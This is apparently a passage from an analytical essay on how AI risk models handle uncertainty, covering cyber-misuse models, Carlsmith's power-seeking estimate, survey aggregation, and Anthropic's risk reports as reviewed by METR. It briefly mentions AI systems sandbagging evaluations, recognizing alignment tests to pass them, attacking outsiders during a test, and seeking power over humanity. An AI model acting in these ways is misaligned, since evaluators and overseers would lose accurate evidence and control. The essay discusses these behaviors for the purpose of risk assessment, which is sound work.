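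The single loop suits one of SaferAI's stated aims, which is to support claims such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". That claim is about an average, and the program outputs a distribution over averages. SaferAI also promises claims of the form "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" in the method's abstract, and states in a list of principles that the simulations capture the "large natural variation" in outcomes. A loop that draws only averages can't support those claims or capture that variation. In the power-grid example, it would put the chance of a $1 billion year at zero.

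How much it matters to leave out chance variation depends on the kind of attack. If an average of 10,000 attacks succeed each year and each costs $100,000, total damage averages $1 billion. Under the Poisson assumption, chance moves that total by only about 1% in a typical year, which is far smaller than the experts' disagreements. The omission therefore probably does little harm to a model of frequent small crimes, at least for typical years. It matters much more in a model of sabotage at a large power facility, where most years would presumably have no successful attack.

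A second loop would be easy to add for the number of successes, though the analyst could avoid needing one by calculating 1 − exp(−λs) in each run and averaging the results. Damage is harder, because the experts gave a range for the average damage per attack but were never asked how much damage varies between attacks, and simulation can't recover that variation from their answers.

Murray and colleagues warn that their estimates cover uncertainty about the mean but not the full range of outcomes, so the method probably underestimates total risk when a few outcomes are far larger than the rest. They recommend modeling extreme losses separately. The paper on the nine models makes the same point about damage per attack, and adds that decision makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed some sum to an expected value.

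Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed each year and nearly all cost $100,000, but one in 100,000 spreads out of control and costs $10 billion. The average cost per attack is about $200,000, and half of that comes from an event that happens about once a century. An expert who has seen several thousand ordinary cases could easily estimate the average at $100,000. Even with the correct average, the model would give expected damage of $200 million a year, although 99 years in 100 would cost about $100 million and the other would cost more than $10 billion.

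The phrase "tail risk" can obscure this difference. The SaferAI paper's curves for annual damage spread out as AI improves, which the paper says captures an increase in tail risk. The curves show the range of average annual damage that the experts think possible, so their long tails represent the chance that the average is much worse than expected, not how bad the worst years are.

### Ignorance that several inputs share

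After the program picks an expert and a benchmark score, the nine models include little else that links that expert's errors about different steps of an attack. Jackson and colleagues, in their account of a workshop with 22 experts, say that most current models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. They understand why modelers avoid correlations, since ten parameters have 45 pairs and each pair might need its own.

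The error can be large in a long chain. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the average success rate of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the ten unknown rates are independent, the predictive probability that an attack gets through all ten steps is about 0.1%. If the rates are either all high or all low, it is 5.4%. The experts' estimate for each step would be the same in both cases.

A mistake in testing could affect all nine models at once. Murray and colleagues note that their results depend on accurate evaluations of the AI system. If testers used weak elicitation, or the system sandbagged, every model that relies on the benchmark score would produce estimates that are too low. They expect that, in a full analysis, the probability of such an error would be more influential than any other parameter. This probability is an unknown constant for each AI system, and the present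 models represent it only if the modeler enters a distribution over benchmark scores instead of a single score.

Access to the AI system raises a similar issue. SaferAI assumes that attackers can get past a developer's safeguards, and suggests that a later version might multiply by the probability that they can. A 50% probability could mean that half of all gangs find a way through, or that there is an even chance that someone publishes a trick that works for everybody. Suppose gangs would succeed ten times a year with full access and twice without it. If half of them find a way through, the rate is about 6. If access depends on a published trick, the rate is either 2 or 10, and next year's count is much harder to predict, as in the earlier example with those two rates. A model that only multiplies by 50% gives the same expected damage in both cases.

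### Three factors in one formula

The formula that multiplies the probabilities of capability, misuse and harm comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, because there is too little history to support anything finer. The bands express ignorance honestly, but multiplying them widens the uncertainty. If an assessor knows each of the three factors only to within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

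Whether a given AI system has the capability under a stated way of testing it is fixed, so the first factor is a credence. The answer is the same for every user of that system, and better tests could reveal it. But Wisakanto and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how AI systems make decisions, and each new version brings a new unknown constant.

The second factor involves chance, because misuse happens repeatedly and an observer could in principle count it. It also involves ignorance about how many people would attempt misuse and how they would respond to safeguards. Harm after misuse likewise involves both chance and ignorance, since some attempts fail by luck and nobody knows the average success rate well.

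The second and third factors have to refer to the same unit, which is easy to overlook in the formula. Suppose there is a 50% credence that the capability exists. If it does, people will make 100 attempts in a year, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, so misuse during the year is practically certain. An assessor who enters 1% for the third factor gets a risk of 0.5%. But if the second factor covers misuse at any time in the year, the third has to cover harm from all the year's misuse, which has a probability of 63%. The correct risk is about 32%.

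### A network for phishing

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where the probability of each variable's states depends on the states of the variables that point to it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using these networks to decide when an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. They object to fixed cut-offs that sort systems into safe and dangerous, and want probabilities that change as evidence comes in.

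The paper's worked example is phishing. Its variables include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well AI chooses and studies its targets, how much of a campaign it can automate, and how much it has increased the number of attacks. The paper gives evidence for each. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on the links in automatically researched and written messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier, although AI is only one possible cause.

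Jackson and colleagues describe the probabilities in their network as "plausible ranges rather than calibrated frequentist probabilities", which suggests that they regard them as credences. Yet several variables describe events that repeat. One example they give, the probability that an attack payload written by AI is of expert quality, could be either the share of payloads that reach that standard or a credence that the AI system can reach it at all.

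The difference matters once an analyst enters evidence. Suppose the network sets this probability at 30%, and the analyst then sees one expert-quality payload. If the 30% was a credence that the system could ever produce one, it should rise to 100%. If it was a well-measured share of payloads, the chance that the next one is expert-quality is still 30%. If it was a rough estimate of that share, the chance should rise to somewhere between 30% and 100%, depending on how rough the estimate was.

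For the last case, Jackson and colleagues propose weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from a data set of a certain size. An expert might put the click rate at 30%, with the confidence of someone who had watched 20 people. If 54 of the next 100 people click, the estimate becomes (6 + 54) / 120, or 50%. This works well when the variable is a rate and the 100 people resemble future targets. For a settled yes-or-no fact about an AI system, the network needs a separate variable that every later use of the system shares.

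A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop of arrows, so it can't represent an ongoing cycle in which attackers change their methods when they notice that a filter works, and defenders then change the filter. It can represent one round of this cycle, or a fixed average over many, so its attack rates, like the small model's, are conditional on a particular state of the defenses.

### Estimates of biological risk

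Murray and colleagues also describe two sets of estimates from 2025, one by Righetti on bioterrorism and one by Halstead and Righetti on computer worms. Both are estimates of what would follow from a hypothetical test result. For example, suppose a test showed that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti estimates how much that would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a terrorist acting alone.

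The ten points are an assumption, so this model doesn't need a probability for them. Anyone estimating the actual risk does need one, and the wide margin of error in the trial with novices shows how hard it would be to determine. The share of people with the ability is a frequency, because people differ in skill. It is also an unknown constant for a given AI system and population, so the same error in estimating it applies to everyone who might use that system to plan an attack. Undergraduates may also be a poor reference class, since the few people who want to cause an epidemic are not a random sample of them.

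In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate annual probabilities directly. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Each answer is a predictive probability, in which the expert has already averaged over ignorance and chance.

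This matters little for a single year. Over twenty years, the same 1.5% means a risk of 26% if it is a known annual chance, but only 9.6% if it comes from a 10% credence that the true chance is 15% a year and a 90% credence that it is zero. An expert with either view would give the same answer to the question.

The choice of the median also matters, because two studies could elicit identical opinions and publish very different estimates if one used the median and the other the mean. If five experts give 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, their median is 0.3%. A simulation that picked one expert at random for each run, as SaferAI's does, would give their mean of 2.3%, which is almost eight times as high. The median protects the result from one eccentric answer, while using the mean assumes that each expert is equally likely to be right.

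The table below applies three questions to each model's main inputs: what repeats, which cases share a value, and what information would help.

| Model | Input | Label its authors give or imply | Label the questions suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Hardest benchmark task the AI system can solve | Known score, or a distribution if uncertain | Unknown constant under stated test conditions, shared by all attackers |
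| | Number of attackers and attempts per attacker | Epistemic: an uncertain mean | Both: counts vary around an unknown rate that depends on defenses |
| | Chance of success at each step | Epistemic: an uncertain mean | Both: luck and skill vary, while ignorance of the average is shared |
| | Damage per successful attack | Epistemic: an uncertain mean | Both, with rare extreme losses that need their own distribution |
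| Three-factor formula | Capability exists | One probability, in a broad band | Unknown constant for each version of the AI system |
| | Capability is misused | One probability, in a broad band | Both: repeated choices by people who respond to safeguards |
| | Harm follows misuse | One probability, in a broad band | Both, once the formula states whether it covers one attempt or a year |
| Phishing network | Quality of AI-written attacks | Implied epistemic: a plausible range | Unknown constant if it means ability, both if it means a share of attacks |
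| | Volume of phishing | Implied epistemic: a plausible range | Both: a count around a rate that drifts |
| Bioterrorism estimate | Increase in the share of people able to make a pathogen | Fixed by assumption | Unknown constant for a given AI system and population |
| | Epidemic caused by a lone terrorist | One probability | Both: a rare event with a poorly known rate |
| Epidemic forecast | Epidemic in a given year | One probability from each expert | Both, already averaged together |

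## How published misalignment models treat their inputs

Misuse models include some countable events, such as phishing attacks. Misalignment models include far fewer, because no AI system has ever taken power from humanity. The best-known misalignment model is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it while working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

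In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 without anyone having intended it. He focuses on APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six steps, and he assigns each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

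| Step | Credence | Running product | What the credence is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | The pace of progress in one history |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | How useful such systems are |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | An unknown constant: the difficulty of alignment |
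| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | The combined result of many systems and situations |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | One outcome |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Partly a question of values |

Carlsmith describes these numbers as subjective and unstable. They aren't frequencies, because there is only one history between 2021 and 2070. Step 4 comes closest to a frequency, since people might deploy many systems, each with some chance of seeking power. But nobody knows the rate per system, and Carlsmith's 65% already averages over the possible rates. Step 6 resembles the dispute over "meaningful uplift", because people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about how bad it was.

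Multiplying the six probabilities is valid even if the steps are related, as long as each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps hold. Carlsmith warns that people find this hard. If he had forgotten to assume step 3 when estimating step 4, and so had put it at 40%, the total would have dropped to 3.2%. He also warns that the number of steps can affect the answer. Someone reluctant to go above 90% on any step will give ten near-certain steps a combined probability of only 35%. As a check, he compressed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this check is weak because he was already used to the longer version.

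When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into all six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He treats his 5% estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps were false. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

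In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives no new numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect faster progress or harder alignment. The difference matters today because AI has advanced so far since 2021 that step 1 should now have a much higher probability. Setting it to 100% and leaving the other steps unchanged gives an overall estimate of 7.9%.

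### A much lower estimate from similar steps

In 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. It estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone developed artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities, or AGI). A health economist entered an essay arguing that the risk was probably far lower, because people reason badly about long chains of uncertain probabilities.

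The economist surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that AGI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from AI outside human control.

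The economist then wrote a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The economist summarized them using the geometric mean of odds, which gave a probability of 1.6%. This method converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of all n odds, and converts the result back to a probability.

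The essay explains that high and low answers don't cancel out in a product, so a single low answer is enough to make the whole risk low. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

The economist took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when there are so many stars. Scientists often estimate the number of alien civilizations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly picked a published estimate at random for each factor. They argued for looking at the chance that there are no other civilizations, which can be large even if the average number is high. The essay quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's example of a coin toss that decides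 whether the universe will contain 10 billion alien civilizations or none. The average is 5 billion, but it should not be surprising to see none.

### Averaging uncertain probabilities

The comparison with aliens fails because the number of civilizations is a count, and the average of a count can be a poor guide to the chance that it is zero. Carlsmith's steps produce a probability. If an analyst is unsure which of several probabilities is right, the predictive probability is their ordinary average, as it was for coin B. One commenter on the essay pointed out that if a coin toss decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%.

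Nor does uncertainty about independent factors lower their average product. For two uncertain probabilities X and Y,

E(XY) = E(X)E(Y) + Cov(X, Y),

and the covariance, the last term, is zero if they are independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The average is 25%, exactly what two steps known to be 50% would give. If the two are always both high or both low, the product is 1% or 81%, and the average rises to 41%.

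The geometric mean of odds for the four independent cases gives a probability of about 12.5%. Someone who bet at that probability would accept $13 for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, although the ticket is worth $25. The most common results are low, as the economist said, but the rare high ones raise the average to 25%.

The survey itself confirms this. Commenters asked the economist to combine the answers in other ways, with these results:

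| How the answers are combined | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary average for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then take the ordinary average | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
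| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The second and third rows agree, so the spread of answers did not affect the average. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average. The geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. That raised the estimate when the economist applied it to single steps, where many answers were high, and lowered it when the economist applied it to the products, many of which were tiny.

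Another commenter showed that 1.6% can't be the overall probability if we accept the simulation's results. About 7.6% of the simulated risks were above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

The economist replied that either average was defensible and that the spread of risks mattered more than any single number. Several commenters agreed that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for pooling the forecasts of equally well-informed people, and in some tests it has outperformed the ordinary average. But pooling opinions differs from averaging over hypotheses. One commenter suggested using the geometric mean to choose a distribution for each step and the ordinary average after that. This seems a reasonable compromise because the final bets are then consistent with the beliefs used as inputs.

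### Opinions that go together

The fifth row of the table is much higher than the third because people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others. Mixing their answers at random removes this correlation. In a commenter's extreme example, one expert gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their probabilities for all six steps together are one in a million and 94%. An analyst who thinks one of the two is right about everything, but doesn't know which, should say 47%. A program that picks an expert separately for each step gives an average of 2.6%. SaferAI's simulation avoids this problem by using one expert's estimates throughout each run.

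The economist called correlation the strongest objection to the essay, but thought the links between survey answers were too weak to overturn its conclusion. Merging closely related steps still left many simulated risks very low. The economist estimated that ignoring correlation might have cut the result by about half, which is tolerable in a rough estimate that aims only to get within a factor of ten. But the essay asks a funder to move from 15% to 1.6%, a change of about a factor of ten, so an error of half is a large part of the dispute.

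It is also doubtful that the simulated results describe possible worlds. A commenter imagined two people who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both write "50%" on the survey, so the simulation treats them identically, though only the second believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds. Because the survey asked for single probabilities, each person had already averaged over chance and ignorance. The simulation can therefore show how much people disagree but can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty within each person's estimate.

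This objection weakens the essay's number more than its practical advice. The economist compared the problem to buying a house in an area where the average risk of fire is 10% a year. If houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and the others 1%, the buyer should find out who did the wiring. Similarly, the essay recommends more research into whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take over, because the answers to that question best separated its low-risk results from its high-risk ones. That research is worth doing if the answer is a fact that can be discovered, but it would be worth much less if the outcome depended on something like a coin toss in 2040, because nobody could learn the result in advance.

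### Other routes and the order of events

Some commenters objected to the chain of steps itself. Each doubtful step makes the final outcome less likely, so the estimated risk depends on whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival. If survival has six requirements, each with a 60% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is 95%. Nate Soares had criticized Carlsmith's model in this way, arguing that catastrophe may be the default and that avoiding it requires several successes. The commenter who pressed this point hardest thought a survey built on Soares's version would be just as biased in the opposite direction.

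The economist replied that critics who favored a different structure should publish it with numbers, and that whether a model multiplies or adds probabilities should depend on how the world works. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tried to do this. It built on an earlier map of arguments about AI risk by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and its diagram allowed several routes to a catastrophe instead of a single chain. The economist later wrote that the project seemed to have ended after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose money had paid for the Future Fund.

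A second essay by the economist, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, addressed a structural limitation of Carlsmith's chain, which has no dates within it and so can't represent a race between catastrophe and a solution to alignment. The new model simulated that race, keeping the probability of each step fixed at the survey average and drawing the dates from the survey. It counted an AI catastrophe only if it came before both a full solution to alignment and any unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war. The estimated risk from AI outside human control fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

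Here uncertainty does change the predictive probability. The median respondent expected any catastrophe to occur between 2054 and 2057, and alignment to be solved in 2060. In a model that used only those medians, the solution would always come too late. But about a fifth of respondents put the solution first, so in a model that draws dates from the whole range, it sometimes comes in time. Replacing distributions with their averages can change the probability that one date precedes another, although it doesn't change the expected product of independent factors.

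Some of the fall is not reassuring, because part of the probability moved to other disasters. The simulation also appears to draw each date separately, which repeats the problem with correlation. Suppose one person expects a catastrophe in 2040 and a solution in 2045, while another expects them in 2070 and 2075. If a program mixes their answers, a quarter of its runs pair a solution in 2045 with a catastrophe in 2070, so the solution comes in time even though both people expect it to come too late.

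### The missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by deriving it from a trusted theory, or by appealing to personal judgment. Car insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether humans would lose control of a superintelligent system.

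That leaves judgment, and judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust them about a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that someone who reports the true probabilities does better.

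Narayanan and Kapoor accept, in principle, giving a probability to a unique event. But they hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on probabilities it can't justify to them, and they recommend measures that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid acting on a probability, even when they decide to do nothing. Carlsmith makes this point in defending his own estimates. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $1 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs, the rule is worthwhile if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, even if no official writes a number down. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two of them can't be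 confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

This reply justifies having a credence, but it doesn't make any particular credence reliable. How much that matters depends on the decision. If the tournament's AI experts thought the disaster was as likely as extinction, everyone in the middle half of the group would support the $1 billion rule. If the rule cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and they would be split. Carlsmith's 5% is useful as a statement of what one careful person believed and why, but it would be a mistake to trust it as much as an accident rate.

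### Assessments in words

AI developers now publish their own assessments of misalignment, usually in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several models, including Mythos 5, which attacked outsiders during AISI's test. The report distinguishes misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive. Anthropic considers the pervasive kind "very unlikely" and the expected harm from the other two "low". A likelihood suits pervasive misalignment because it is close to a yes-or-no fact about a model, while expected harm suits a disposition that appears only in some contexts because the harm depends on how often those contexts arise.

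Anthropic gives four reasons for calling pervasive misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion if they don't share a flaw. Suppose the first three leave a 10% credence in pervasive misalignment, and the tests would miss it one time in five and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the credence to about 2%. If there is also a 30% chance that a misaligned model would recognize the tests and always pass, the credence falls only to about 5%. Anthropic lists underestimated test recognition as a limitation of its argument, but verbal labels make it hard to see how much this would matter.

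Verbal risk ratings are also hard to compare over time. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By 2026 the rating had changed to "low". The change might mean that the risk had doubled, that it had grown a hundredfold, or that different people had chosen the words.

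METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the misalignment argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They give less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

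In the small model's terms, METR relies more on a low q (the chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe) than on a low m (the credence that the model is misaligned). Suppose one analyst puts m at 10% and q at 0.1%, and another puts m at 0.1% and q at 10%. Both estimate a risk of one in 10,000. If q then rises to 50% for a more capable model and m stays the same, the first analyst's estimate rises to 5% and the second's to only 0.05%. Readers couldn't tell these two cases apart from a verdict of "low" alone, so METR's explanation is more useful than its verdict.

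METR's agreement is also not an independent second opinion, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and any evidence in it that misled Anthropic could have misled them too. They did catch one weakness that outsiders couldn't, because they saw examples left out of the public version that made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

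METR had much more access to private data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low.

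## Causes of harm that the model leaves out

All of these models and assessments cover only the causes of catastrophe that somebody thought of and chose to include. Suppose a model covers hackers and misaligned systems but leaves out crashes that well-behaved AI agents cause together. For example, thousands of agents managing company bank accounts might all withdraw money at the first sign of trouble. To account for such crashes, an analyst has to ask whether these agents can cause them at all and, if so, how often they will.

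The design of the agents and the banking system already determines whether a crash is possible, so the analyst's probability that one is possible is a credence. The rate of crashes may be a frequency, because bad days in the markets recur. If the analyst has a 20% credence that a crash is possible and thinks that, if so, it has a 10% chance of happening each year, the omitted cause adds 2 percentage points to next year's risk.

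Modelers are sometimes unsure only how often an omitted cause occurs, or only whether it exists. Earthquakes certainly happen, so a model of a power station that ignores them is missing only their frequency. If an AI system might have a flaw that would cause a disaster on its first day of use, the only question is whether the flaw exists.

### Known and unknown omissions

Nuclear engineers call doubt about what a model omits *completeness uncertainty*. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) use the term in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment.) They class this uncertainty as epistemic even when the missing event is random, as an earthquake is.

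A model's omissions can be known or unknown. Analysts may knowingly leave out a cause of harm because modelling it would cost too much, as when a plant has no earthquake model. They may also believe the cause is negligible, or have no agreed method for modelling it, as with the effects of ageing equipment or bad management.

Drouin and colleagues give plant operators three ways to deal with a known omission. An operator can add the missing part to the model. It can narrow its proposal until the missing part no longer matters. For example, an operator with no model of accidents during shutdown might leave unchanged all the equipment the plant relies on during shutdown. Or it can show that the omission is too small to affect the decision.

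Some omissions are easy to dismiss, such as avalanches at a plant in a desert. For others, the analyst can calculate an upper limit on the harm by assuming the worst. For fires, that means assuming that every fire in a room destroys everything in it, that sprinklers never work and that operators always make mistakes. The same method would suit some AI risks. If a model of AI-assisted fraud leaves out 200 accounts that hold at most $10,000 each, the omitted losses can't exceed $2 million, which hardly matters if the model's estimate is $1 billion.

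An upper limit is harder to set for a catastrophe. Drouin and colleagues base it on the worst "credible" outcome, one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. AI experts disagree about which catastrophes are credible, so the limit would depend heavily on which experts the analyst asked.

No calculation can include causes that nobody has thought of, so Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, monitoring and overlapping layers of protection to guard against them. An AI developer can similarly limit how much money a system may spend, or make sure that staff can shut it down, without knowing what might go wrong.

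### The leak term

A modeler who wants a number for the missing causes can add a *leak term*, which is a probability for everything the model does not represent. It usually goes into an OR gate, the part of a risk diagram where any one of several causes is enough to produce the harm. If the causes are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, and the leak has probability ℓ, then

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

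With a modeled risk of 1% and a leak of 2%, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. The total is slightly below 3% because both causes could occur in the same year.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI acknowledge in a footnote that including a leak term is normal practice and that they haven't included every path to success. They set the leak term to zero "for the sake of simplicity". In this example, leaving it out would reduce the estimate by two thirds.

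They also set the leak to zero in their AND gates, where an attack needs every step to succeed. A leak there is the chance that an attacker finds a way around the listed steps. If an attack has three steps with a 20% chance each, the modeled probability is 0.8%. A 1% chance of bypassing all three raises it to 1.8%. Each extra step lowers the modeled probability, so a leak of a given size matters more in a model with more steps.

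Experts' estimates may already include some of the risk from causes the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates the chance that a state's hackers get into a network can allow for routes that nobody has listed. If the modelers ask about three named routes instead, the estimates leave out any others. A model built on those three estimates should include a leak term, which is a probability that covers unlisted causes, but adding one to a model that uses the overall estimate might count the same routes twice.

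The model also leaves out whole scenarios. Experts told Murray and colleagues that AI might produce new kinds of attack, such as AI agents using AI worms against self-driving cars. In December 2025, the researchers thought such attacks were probably a small part of the risk over the following twelve months, so an estimate for 2027 would need a new judgment.

According to Jackson and colleagues, the experts at the 2026 workshop worried that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Nobody has an objective test of how many scenarios are enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, and there are no past cases of loss of control to check a list of scenarios against. Touzet and colleagues also find that published scenarios tend to cover one type of risk and usually don't trace the whole path from hazard to harm.

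An estimate that leaves out some causes of harm is a lower bound only if it doesn't overstate the risk from the included causes by more than the missing ones would add. Suppose the included causes carry a 1% risk and the missing ones another 1%, but the experts were too pessimistic and the model gives 4%. The true risk is about 2%, so the model's estimate is about twice that.

Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds less suitable for setting safety thresholds, but still useful for comparing interventions. These comparisons can mislead when an intervention also reduces risk from causes the model leaves out. Suppose the modeled risk is 1% and the missing causes add 2%. A filter that halves only the modeled risk brings the total down to 2.5%, while a reliable way to shut the system down might halve both parts and bring it to 1.5%. In a model without a leak, the two measures look equally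 good because both halve the modeled risk.

### The chance that the model itself is wrong

A leak adds missing causes to a model that is otherwise right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. When a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. A catastrophe has to happen either with A true or with A false, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). Writing each term as a conditional probability gives

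P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an AI risk model gives an annual risk of 0.1%. The analyst is 95% confident in the model and would put the risk at 2% if it were wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.1% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.05 = 0.095% + 0.1% = 0.195%,

or about twice the stated risk. Slightly more than half of it comes from the 5% chance that the model is wrong, and no amount of refinement within the model would reduce that part.

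The correction can also lower an estimate. If the model had given 10%, the same doubts would reduce it to 9.6%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can raise or lower a probability, but they are concerned with very low stated risks, where almost any alternative is higher.

Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A safety study for an American particle collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the study's upper limit on the risk.

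That study did wrongly rely on the Earth's survival as evidence, since nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers corrected this. Their new estimate of the risk was even lower, which shows that a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean the thing is dangerous.

Some errors of this kind are omissions. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected the contribution of lithium-7 even though they understood the relevant physics. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

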